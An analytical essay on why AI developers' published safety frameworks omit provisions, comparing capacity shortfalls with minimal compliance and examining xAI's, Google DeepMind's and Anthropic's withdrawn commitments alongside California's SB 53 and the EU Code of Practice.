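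AI developers face both conditions. Outsiders see little of their testing, and governments, customers, investors and safety researchers want different things from them. This secrecy makes deliberate gaps more likely, but Crilly and colleagues point out that some managers have a reason to let outsiders in, because a company that others can't observe has trouble proving it is trustworthy. Muddling through doesn't fit well under either capacity shortfall or minimal compliance. For example, a large company may employ someone who could write an excellent testing clause, but the people drafting the framework never consulted that person's department.

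*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes another kind of decoupling, between means and ends, as more common and more consequential than a gap between policy and practice. A developer could run every test it promised, on time, and still not reduce any risk because the tests miss the danger. Neither a capacity shortfall nor minimal compliance, as defined here, covers this failure, since the provision is present and the developer carries it out.

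### The argument for design

A critic who accuses a company of minimal compliance usually relies on four premises:

1. The missing provision was cheap to write.
2. The company had the means to supply it.
3. A public model existed that the company could have copied.
4. No other reason explains the omission.

If a provision takes little effort to write, and the company had the resources and a public example to follow, that shows only that the company could have included it. A claim about motive must also rule out other reasons for the omission. For example, Cohere named its final decision-maker in one sentence, so the effort required can hardly explain why another company doesn't say who decides, but that company might still have an innocent reason.

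One objection to the premise about cost is that a promise that is easy to write can be expensive to keep. "An independent laboratory will run an uplift trial on every new model" takes a few seconds to type, but each trial could take months. An honest company that can't afford the trials should leave the sentence out. The critic therefore has to consider the cost of keeping a promise, and fewer omissions then look suspicious. Those that still do include omitting the decision-maker's title, the date of the next review, and the reasons for leaving out a risk.

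A developer's wealth is also a poor measure of its capacity, because the safety team may not control the budget and there may be too few specialists to hire. In an arms control example from Chayes and Chayes, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from American and West German companies, although those two governments presumably had as much will and ability as any to control such exports. The objection to using wealth as a measure is weak for provisions that don't require specialists.

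Developers had public examples of safety frameworks to draw on. In August 2024, months before the Paris deadline, METR published a guide to what the three early frameworks had in common, with excerpts. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models trail the leaders, and it starts with preliminary tests that require few resources. In *Published company policies*, an index of the frameworks, METR also offers to talk to developers that are considering one.

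But some of the texts that late adopters might have copied came too late, and none was complete. Naver and Magic published in the summer of 2024, when they could draw on little besides the three early frameworks. METR (2025) wrote a fuller example, with sections on responsibilities and resources, only after all nine late adopters had published. The pre-frontier template leaves many details as placeholders, and METR says its examples are illustrations, not recommendations. Stelling and colleagues caution that a practice that works for one company may not work for another. A company that copies a clause nobody there knows how to carry out can also end up with the kind of hollow policy that Meyer and Rowan describe.

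The weakest premise is that no other reason explains the omission. Critics can't see inside the company and can rule out only the reasons they think of.

### Reasons that fit neither label

A company could leave out a provision for at least six other reasons. Each can explain some omissions but not others, which gives outsiders a way to check a company's excuse.

A company that believes its models are too weak for the risk to arise has little reason to spend months defining thresholds or designing safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may also face less outside pressure to show that they manage risk thoroughly. But having weak models doesn't explain why a framework leaves out who approves a release, or when the company will check whether its models are still weak.

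Fear of legal liability would show up mainly in the verbs. A lawyer might leave a long description of the company's testing alone but change "will" to "may" throughout. California's SB-53, for instance, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues answer that such exposure is the very accountability that frameworks should provide. The line between this motive and minimal compliance is thin, since a company that fears liability could also have made the promise. The difference is that it might have promised more if the law had protected honest mistakes. (SB-53 itself can't explain the wording of frameworks from early 2025, because it became law later that year.)

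Secrecy can justify withholding an attack scenario or the layout of a company's security systems, because attackers could use them, but it hardly justifies leaving out the date of a review or the reviewer's job title.

A company that publishes its models' weights can't recall them, monitor how people use them or add a filter afterwards, so it can't honestly promise to withdraw a dangerous model from everyone who has downloaded it. This limit comes from its business model, and hiring more safety staff wouldn't remove it. The limit makes testing before release more important, so it doesn't excuse a vague testing clause.

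Some companies may defer to their home government, either by waiting for national rules or by giving officials details they don't give the public. G42, for example, promises "more detailed information" to the government of the United Arab Emirates. The public framework then understates the company's commitments, but outsiders can confirm this only if the government tells them what it received.

Finally, a company may sincerely doubt the science. Cohere gives this reason for leaving out nuclear risks and self-replicating models. Others argue that rigid commitments distort the assessment of a poorly understood risk. Doubt is most convincing when the company states it and says what evidence would change its mind. If a framework doesn't mention a risk at all, readers have no reason to assume that doubt explains the omission.

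These reasons can also combine with capacity shortfall and minimal compliance. For example, a company with weak models might leave out thresholds because it sees no danger yet, and leave out audits because nobody required them.

### Adoption problems and innovation problems

Stelling and colleagues distinguish adoption problems from innovation problems, which can help narrow the question. If some companies have written good provisions but most have not, the industry may have an adoption problem, in which mature practices exist but few companies use them. If even the best provisions are poor, it may have an innovation problem, in which nobody has yet developed practices worth adopting.

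Their scores separate the two fairly clearly. The table divides the gap between the median company's score and a perfect score into the part that adopting peers' best provisions would close and the part that would remain. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the first part as a share of the whole gap.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Median to ceiling | Ceiling to 100% | Share peers' provisions would close |
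|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points | 69% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points | 42% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points | 37% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points | 61 points | 27% |

Developers can copy risk officers, board committees and internal audits from older industries, so governance seems to be mainly a matter of adopting existing practices. Risk analysis seems to require more innovation, because developers need ways to measure dangers that have never occurred.

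The median score, though, is only three points higher in governance than in risk analysis. If a lack of methods were the main obstacle, the gap should be much larger, because the methods in governance are old. This is only weak evidence that something other than missing methods holds companies back, because the two dimensions use different criteria and a score of 20% may not mean the same thing in both.

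Even where the highest score is low, better provisions may have been possible, since all twelve companies may have been equally reluctant. Nine of them score 0% on committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three score no more than 10%. But researchers have published methods for such searches, and the first version of OpenAI's framework promised a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk. Similarly, a company can already state the largest probability of disaster it would accept, although it would need new science to show that it had stayed below that figure.

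The distinction is more useful for classifying provisions than for classifying companies. If several companies have written a good rule on internal audit, such a rule is possible, whichever company lacks it. But the missing rule counts as an adoption problem both for a start-up with nobody to do the auditing and for a large corporation with an audit department that its framework doesn't mention.

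Stelling and colleagues score Microsoft and Amazon below Anthropic and OpenAI on corporate governance, despite the two companies' long experience of it. They suggest that AI may require different governance practices, that the companies may not have prioritized applying their experience to their frameworks, or that their incentives or capacity may differ. Only some of these possibilities would amount to minimal compliance. Calling the gap an adoption problem implies that ways to fill it were known, but not that a particular company was able to use them.

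### Five tests

Evidence about a particular company has to come from what it left out and what it did. The two explanations predict different results on five tests:

| Test | If the cause is a capacity shortfall | If the cause is minimal compliance by design |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the missing provision | Expensive and technically difficult provisions are missing, and cheap ones are present | Provisions that would restrict the company are missing, even cheap ones |
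| Wealth of the company | Richer companies leave out less | Richer companies leave out about as much as poorer ones |
| Outside help | The framework improves once the company gets help | The company declines help, or uses it only for provisions that don't restrict it |
| Removal of text | The company withdraws promises it couldn't carry out, and explains why | The company withdraws workable promises, especially shortly before they would apply |
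| Conduct when a duty falls due | The company acts late or incompletely, and says so | The company ignores the duty, or finds a reading under which it doesn't apply |

The cost test works best on promises that take little effort to write and keep. Applying it requires some judgment about which provisions would restrict a company, and a critic can get either result by choosing convenient examples. A fair version would list the low-effort provisions first, then check which ones each framework contains.

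Comparing companies by wealth is easy but gives the least reliable result. Rich companies have more specialists, which should improve their frameworks. They also have more lawyers and more to lose in court, which could make their frameworks vaguer even if they manage risk well. If rich and poor companies leave out the same amount of detail, these effects may have cancelled out.

Offering outside help is one way to tell a capacity shortfall from minimal compliance. The test comes from the Montreal Protocol. If a country says it can't report its emissions, someone can offer to help and see whether the reports arrive. The results are harder to interpret for AI companies, because those that accept help probably care more about their frameworks to begin with. The adviser may also grade the framework, as SaferAI did for G42. And a company that writes a clause with help may still be unable to carry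 it out.

A provision that a company removed is more informative than one it never wrote, because the company clearly knew how to write it. The company may still have found the provision unworkable. A dated explanation helps outsiders tell whether it did, particularly if the company gives it before the provision would have delayed a product. Stelling and colleagues write that without one, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening, and suggest that this may matter particularly when a change comes near a high-stakes release decision. A company can write a misleading explanation, but critics can then compare it with what the company does next.

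Conduct is probably the best of the five tests, although outsiders can rarely apply it. Japan's conduct under the Washington Naval Treaty, an arms control agreement negotiated after the First World War, shows what to look for. Japan could plausibly argue about what counted as a fortification, since the treaty left such terms undefined, but it had no such argument for a cruiser 20% heavier than it had announced. Downs and colleagues use this example to show that real ambiguity in one clause doesn't excuse deliberate violations of another.

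In the 1980s the American government wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, which a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted. It set up a special legal unit that checked each test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the tests were allowed. The rules were secret, so the Soviet side couldn't check them. An AI company that reads its own framework this way may be sincere, but it can't claim that it lacked the staff to deal with the duty.

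Several results that point the same way may be weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause. If a critic starts with even odds between capacity shortfall and minimal compliance, a result that is twice as likely under minimal compliance moves the odds to 2 to 1 for minimal compliance, or a probability of about 67%. Three independent results like this would move the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. But if a cautious legal department is responsible for all three, they count as one result, and the critic should stay near 67%. The cost and wealth tests are especially likely to overlap, because both depend on what the company could afford.

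A generous framework can mislead as well, because a company that is far from any threshold can promise a great deal at almost no cost. Suppose two developers both promise to stop work on any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and stopping would cost either of them $500 million. One has a 60% chance of building such a model within three years, and the other has a 2% chance. The expected cost of the promise is

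0.60 × $500 million = $300 million for the leading developer, and

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million for the other.

The same sentence requires 30 times as much from the leader as from the weaker developer. Stelling and colleagues find top scores among companies outside the frontier and raise the possibility that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the promise is shallow for the weaker developer because it hardly changes what that developer would have done without it. It may become deep later if the developer catches up and leaves the promise in its framework.

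Commitments to act on a fixed schedule largely avoid this problem. G42's promise of an annual audit and Naver's goal of quarterly testing both require work every year, however weak the companies' models are. If a company far behind the frontier visibly keeps such commitments, that is better evidence of its intentions than even the strictest rule for a model it doesn't expect to build.

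## Promises withdrawn and the pull of legal duties

A company can't blame a deleted promise on a lack of drafting skill, so withdrawals are useful evidence about why provisions are missing. Three developers rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and each dropped something that outsiders could have checked:

| Company and versions | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
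| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outsiders will test its safeguards | Outsiders "may" receive unredacted publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI progress accelerates, "e.g. 2x" from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress accelerates from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
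| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Safety cases "will be updated" | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Training pauses if safeguards fall behind | No promise to pause regardless of competitors |

### xAI's draft and Grok 4

xAI's February text was only a draft, which weakens the evidence a little, because a drafter may include a promise before asking the people who would have to carry it out. The August version left out the draft's capability thresholds and its commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. In place of that commitment, xAI says it may show "vetted and qualified" red teams the unredacted versions of its publications. A red team that only reads about a filter can't find out whether the filter works.

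The change about law enforcement is the hardest to explain by a lack of resources, since a company doesn't need biosecurity specialists to contact the police. If xAI was concerned that promising to report "immediately" left no time to check whether a threat was real, it could have promised to report within a day of confirming one. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" throughout the document, which looks more like a lawyer's edit than a response to any particular difficulty.

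xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, between the two versions, without a system card, although it had said it would share its test results. A developer that has finished its tests can summarise them in a few days, so xAI either hadn't finished or chose not to publish in time. Unfinished tests could reflect a lack of capacity, though that would be odd for a company with the staff to build the model. A month later, xAI loosened its written promises. It may have been changing the text to match its conduct, but it could also have started the rewrite before the release.

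### Google DeepMind's missing numbers

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its safety framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of progress that would meet one of its thresholds for automated research. The newer version doesn't specify how much faster progress must be or which years count as "historical".

Whether AI progress counts as having doubled can depend on which years are compared. Suppose the rate of progress grows by half every year. It more than doubles relative to a fixed baseline by the second year, since 1.5² = 2.25. But it is always 1.5 times the previous year's rate, so a year-on-year comparison never shows a doubling, however fast progress becomes.

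Google DeepMind's biological and cyber thresholds also lost detail. Version 2.0 of its framework mentioned "dual-use scientific protocols" and a self-replicating weapon, where version 3.0 refers to uplift in reference scenarios. Version 2.0 also listed the evidence that staff should use for monitoring after release, including attempts at misuse, continued tests of the safeguards and updated threat models. Version 3.0 has only the general phrase "post-market monitoring".

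Most of these details would have been easy to keep in the text, and Google has the resources to monitor its models. A lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain their removal well, except perhaps for the numerical benchmarks, which the company may have found it couldn't measure. The old text was also less exact in places than it looked. It joined the three councils with "and/or", so readers couldn't tell which of them would decide.

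Version 3.1 (April 2026) doesn't appear to have reversed the main losses. It made some provisions stricter, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that its thresholds were still qualitative and that it was still unclear who makes decisions.

### Innocent explanations and how to check them

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, but they don't conclude that either company became less careful. A company might strengthen its internal process while simplifying the public document, or it might have learned that a promise was badly calibrated. If Google had merged its councils, for example, using a generic name in the framework would save it from revising the document after every reorganisation.

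Outsiders can test these explanations more easily when a developer publishes its reasons. Google DeepMind could write one line, "We found no reliable way to measure a doubling", and other researchers could respond with a method. If a developer wrote "We merged the councils", readers could ask what the merged body is called. When a developer gives no reason for a change, critics have nothing to check, so they tend to assume the worst, sometimes unfairly.

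Comparing versions also favours companies that have published only one. NVIDIA never set a capability threshold, so it has none to withdraw. Anthropic has published nine versions, all listed in METR's index, so anyone can look for deletions. Anyone can also see that OpenAI dropped its 2023 promise of a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk. Counting withdrawals would therefore make the safety-adjacent developers look worse than companies that promised less from the start.

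### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's original policy stated that its safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause unilaterally. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained the decision at length.

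Anthropic's main argument, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it, is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused while others continued, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

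The argument has some force, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The argument also applies to almost any expensive safety measure, so a company that fully accepted it could drop most of its promises to take such measures, one at a time. A pledge to pause if named rivals did the same would have addressed the worry about falling behind and left outsiders a commitment they could check.

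Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose the evidence about a new model is ambiguous, and a finding of "crossed" would halt training for six months. Knowing this, some of the people who judge the evidence will be tempted to ask for one more test. If the finding leads only to a published report, they can more easily be candid. This argument is more persuasive because it yields a prediction, which is that Anthropic should now declare thresholds crossed earlier, and on weaker evidence, than under the old rule.

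The timing is consistent with this argument, but also with a commercial motive. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. That is when the temptation to avoid finding that a model has crossed the threshold and the commercial benefit of removing the pause are both greatest.

Some of those involved now object to specific commitments in general. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. One commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.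 Another pointed out that Karnofsky had written a report titled *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

If Karnofsky is right, a late adopter could also have sound reasons for wording its framework loosely, but few have made that case in public. The commenters' complaint also matters for the promises that remain, because a reader who relied on the pause has less reason to rely on whatever replaced it.

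Version 3.0 replaced it with rules about reporting. The policy's table of contents lists separate provisions for choosing external reviewers, the timing and extent of their access, and the required content of their reviews, along with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The policy became more specific about what Anthropic will disclose but less specific about when it will stop. Four more versions followed between April and July 2026. Their known changes include a clearer definition of accelerated research and a revised biological threshold. In July, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to reverse its retreat in version 3.0.

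Anthropic chose to remove one demanding promise and defended that choice in public, which doesn't fit either explanation for missing provisions very well. The company didn't cite a lack of staff or methods, so the removal wasn't a capacity shortfall. It also kept or added much else in the policy, so it wasn't trying to promise as little as possible.

### How far the leaders have closed the gap from above

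The gap between the two groups could narrow because late adopters promise more or because safety-adjacent developers promise less. On pausing, the safety-adjacent developers have clearly moved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the index's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on their pause commitments. (Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes several researchers who share its concerns.)

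SaferAI's scores for stopping rules give a rough idea of the effect. The safety-adjacent developers averaged 37% and the late adopters 26%, with Anthropic's old policy at 50%. If the new policy earned 25%, the safety-adjacent average would fall to

(25 + 50 + 10) / 3 ≈ 28%,

and if it earned nothing, to 20%. Most or all of the lead would disappear without any late adopter improving. Meta has also rewritten its stopping rule, so the late adopters' average may have fallen too.

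The effect on overall specificity is much smaller. Google DeepMind's changes in version 3.0 lowered its scores on four of SaferAI's 65 criteria. If each had average weight and lost 50 points, the total loss would be

4 × (1/65) × 50 ≈ 3 points.

Version 2.0 would then have scored about 23% instead of 20%, raising the safety-adjacent mean from 29% to 30%. xAI is a late adopter, and its changes lowered its scores in the same way, which would have widened the gap slightly.

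The gap between the two groups did not narrow overall in the Future of Life Institute's grades either. Counting each step between grades as one notch, the three safety-adjacent developers averaged a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, and Meta and xAI averaged a D+ both times. Anthropic's rise offset Google DeepMind's fall, and Meta's rise offset xAI's fall. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta shrank from three notches to one, but half of that change came from Meta's improvement.

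So the leaders' retreat explains much of the convergence on pausing but little of the convergence elsewhere. But the grades cover only two late adopters, and the other seven may have changed in ways nobody has scored.

### Why a vague promise is safer in California

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turns a company's published promises into legal duties and took effect in January 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as the first state law of its kind to address potentially catastrophic AI risks.

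The law's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA easily exceed the revenue threshold, so whether they qualify depends on how much computing power they have used for training. A start-up such as Magic probably falls below the revenue threshold.

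*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a covered developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance and risks from its own use of its models. If the company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

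The law doesn't say how detailed the description must be. Suppose one developer writes "We will test every model every three months", and another writes "We will test our models regularly". Both have described an approach. If the first company misses one deadline in ten, it can expect

4 × 0.10 = 0.4 violations a year,

with fines of up to $400,000. The second company could miss the same deadlines, and the Attorney General would struggle to prove that it had broken anything. A company that promised no testing interval at all would be equally safe.

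The fine alone shouldn't worry companies of this size much. Even for the smallest developer the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and a court would probably treat a test run three days late as minor. A public lawsuit might do more harm, by taking up managers' time and driving away customers. The incentive may therefore be modest, but it consistently favours vagueness, because the law doesn't reward a more exact promise.

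SB 53 also excuses a false statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but oddly has no matching exception for a company that tried to follow its framework and failed. An ambitious developer could write its own exception into the framework, for example by allowing a 30-day extension to a deadline if it publishes the reason. That would keep the promise checkable and remove much of the legal risk, though a lawyer might still find it simpler to delete the deadline.

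Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. This uncertainty probably makes lawyers more cautious, since they have to imagine how a prosecutor would read each sentence.

### What the law adds all the same

Other parts of SB 53 discourage vagueness. A covered developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If Google DeepMind replaced its named councils today, it would have to explain why, assuming the change counted as material. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, but a bad one is at least open to criticism. However, having to explain deletions may give companies another reason not to make promises in the first place.

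The law also requires something xAI promised but failed to do. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A release like Grok 4's, with no system card or equivalent report, would now be unlawful for a covered company. Because the law itself specifies what to publish, a developer can't escape the duty by writing a vaguer framework.

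ZwillGen, a law firm, reads the statute as more demanding than the example about testing suggests. It advised developers that they may need to update existing documents to meet the "level of specificity" the law mandates. The firm is right about the subjects a framework must cover. If Naver came under the law, its framework, which has no capability thresholds, would have to explain how the company defines and assesses them. A court might also decide that a single word such as "regularly" doesn't describe an approach. But none of the ten subjects requires a number, a date or a named official.

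Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the statute with ten principles of AI governance, finds only partial or vague alignment, and calls the statute "foundational but limited". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favourable and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The two assessments disagree less than they seem to, since a law can be a good starting point and still let companies disclose very little.

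If these incentives matter, frameworks should now cover more subjects without making firmer promises. The Future of Life Institute saw roughly this pattern in 2026. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. The same gaps existed before the law, so this only weakly supports the legal explanation. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording in the two months before Newsom signed the bill. Their lawyers could have anticipated the law, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced the changes.

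### Anthropic's second document

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in response to the law and published it in December 2025, shortly before the duties took effect. The framework's definition of large-scale harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) closely follows the one in the statute.

Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks" and keeps it separate from its compliance document. If only the compliance document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, Anthropic may not be fined for breaking a promise in the voluntary policy. Courts haven't settled whether the separation has this effect, and the ban on misleading statements would presumably still cover what Anthropic says about its voluntary policy.

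The separation could make the public better or worse off. Because a legal document satisfies the state, Anthropic's researchers can write ambitious promises elsewhere without a lawyer softening the wording. But the Attorney General may then be unable to enforce the most ambitious promises. Readers also have to check two documents to learn what the company must do, and OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework creates the same difficulty.

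SB 53 is a poor explanation for why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. The company removed the pledge seven weeks after the law took effect, but a $1 million fine is trivial compared with the cost of halting training, and Anthropic's stated complaint was too little effective regulation.

### The European alternative

The European Union requires more detail. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage severe risks, and they can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers and use state-of-the-art elicitation when testing for them.

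In California, a developer runs some risk of breaking a precise clause but almost no risk of breaking a vague one. Under the Code, a clause can also be too vague to comply. "Meaningful uplift" by itself would probably not qualify as a measurable tier, because two testers with the same results could disagree about what is meaningful. A promise to test every quarter with plain prompts would satisfy a rule about how often to test but not one about elicitation.

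"State of the art" also leaves room for argument. One advantage of the phrase is that the required effort rises as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. But a company can claim its methods are as good as any, and only someone who has seen several companies' tests could contradict it.

The two systems also differ in who sees the frameworks. Signatories to the Code supply theirs to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain, whereas California requires companies to publish theirs. A company could therefore give European officials an exact threshold and give the public only a vague description.

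American politics partly explains why California chose the looser approach. State bills with the heaviest requirements have failed while more moderate ones have passed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. One of the failed bills, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

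### How detailed should a framework be?

California has yet to settle this question. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as it begins to apply SB 53. The report expects those choices to shape how California manages AI risk for years. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so an answer in California could spread. (One of the report's writers has since joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

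The summary describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering public bodies to verify what they claim. Verification depends on the claims being specific. An official can verify that a company tested a version of its model that didn't refuse requests in March, but can do very little with a statement that the company tests "as appropriate", even with full access to its records, because no record could contradict it.

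Eight days after the Carnegie report, the state went further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

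A state standard would remove the advantage of vagueness for whatever it covered. If every developer had to test quarterly, no company could lower its legal risk by writing "regularly". Companies would still have an incentive to be vague about anything beyond the standard, and some might promise only what it required. The standard would still matter a great deal for late adopters, particularly if "all AI developers" includes companies too small for SB 53. Many late adopters currently promise so little that even a modest standard would be an improvement.

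Some developers want firmer rules too. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). This is consistent with the collective-action argument for dropping unilateral pledges, because a company that fears being the only cautious one should welcome a rule that also binds its competitors. A developer that made this argument and then opposed the resulting bill would be much harder to believe.

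The recommendations aren't law. California's recent laws on AI auditing create a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers and, from 2029, a register of auditors, but Moses notes that neither requires a developer to be audited. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the proposals. New California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. The federal Justice Department, which has a task force that targets state AI laws, could also resist them.

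## The late adopters case by case

xAI's deletions suggest choice more than a lack of means. Most other late adopters have published only one version of their framework, so they have no deleted promises to explain. The evidence about them comes mainly from which provisions they left out, how much money they had, and what they did with outside help. In the verdicts below, low confidence means only slightly likelier than the alternatives, moderate means about two chances in three, and high means about nine in ten.

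This test needs a list of provisions that take little effort to write and only slightly more to follow. Four fit reasonably well: saying who decides on a release, setting an interval between rounds of testing, stating a condition for stopping, and promising a yearly external audit of compliance. The audit is a bigger burden for a start-up than for Microsoft. The table shows which of these provisions appear in the texts in force in 2025.

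| Company | Says who decides | Sets a testing interval | States a stopping condition | Promises an outside compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | No | Yes | Development only | No |
| Naver | Yes | Yes | Deployment only | No |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Deployment only | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Development only | No |
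| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Meta have two of the four provisions on average, as do Magic, Naver and Cohere, which are far smaller. Dropping any one provision leaves the two averages within half a provision of each other. But on SaferAI's full set of 65 criteria, the four larger companies average 18% and the three smaller ones 10%. Money seems to help with the demanding provisions, but it doesn't determine whether a company writes the easy ones.

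### G42 and Magic

G42 describes its framework as a collaboration with SaferAI and METR, and credits them in a press release with helping to shape its governance and its strategies for reducing risk. Both also assessed the finished framework, which came third of twelve in SaferAI's scoring. Their role as both advisers and assessors matters less for METR's count, because anyone can repeat it.

The advice probably influenced particular clauses in G42's framework. METR's template for developers behind the frontier includes a yearly outside audit, full evaluations at least every six months, and permission to clear a model by comparing it with one that others have already tested. G42's framework has a version of all three. METR may have suggested them, or METR and G42 may both have borrowed them from Anthropic, whose 2025 policy had similar provisions.

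Other parts of the framework show less sign of help from advisers. G42 doesn't say who approves a release, a gap any adviser could have pointed out. In its summary, G42 describes the safeguards for the most dangerous models only as "maximum safety protocols" and "maximum security measures", which add nothing to the label "Level 4". Advisers could hardly have supplied the missing detail, because the leading developers haven't worked it out either.

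G42's result could mean that late adopters mainly lacked expertise, or only that a company willing to make promises also seeks advice. Cohere's case favours the second explanation. Cohere (2025) thanked researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute for reviewing its framework. G42 and Cohere, the only two late adopters that acknowledge outside advice, have the highest and lowest SaferAI scores of the nine, respectively.

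G42's advisers, METR and SaferAI, specialise in severe risks from advanced models, while Cohere's reviewers work mostly on AI's effects on people's rights and on society. Each company seems to have consulted people suited to the framework it already wanted to write. G42 also buys American chips that are subject to export controls, so it had a commercial reason to look trustworthy to people who worry about catastrophic misuse.

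G42 very probably lacked expertise and then obtained it, so its problem was a capacity shortfall that the company largely repaired (moderate confidence). Its case doesn't show that the same advice would have fixed the other frameworks.

It is unclear who, if anyone, advised Magic. Its vocabulary suggests at least a close reading of safety research. In METR's excerpts, one of Magic's thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", almost the same phrase that Anthropic used in its 2025 policy. Another is a model that a non-expert could use to synthesise a "viable pandemic agent". But a drafter could have learned this vocabulary from public documents.

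According to WaytoAGI, a directory of AI tools, Magic has raised $515 million and consists of a small group of engineers and researchers. It could afford an auditor but may have nobody with time to design a biology test, which would be consistent with its decision to postpone such tests.

Magic probably deferred its thresholds because it had a small staff and weak models (moderate confidence). It is harder to explain why its framework names no decision-maker. Perhaps the founders decide everything and nobody thought to write it down, but this is a guess. Minimal compliance is an unlikely explanation for these gaps, because Magic wasn't among the original sixteen signatories and published its framework about half a year before the Paris deadline.

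### A template with blanks

METR's template makes safety frameworks easier for everyone to draft. Four-fifths of it is advice, and the rest is a form. A company fills in benchmark scores, job titles and the name of an auditor, and can keep most of the surrounding text.

The first part applies immediately and relies on cheap tests. The company treats its model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

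1. The model scores below chosen limits on public tests of general ability, such as exam questions, mathematics and programming.
2. It scores below separate limits on inexpensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
3. The company hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

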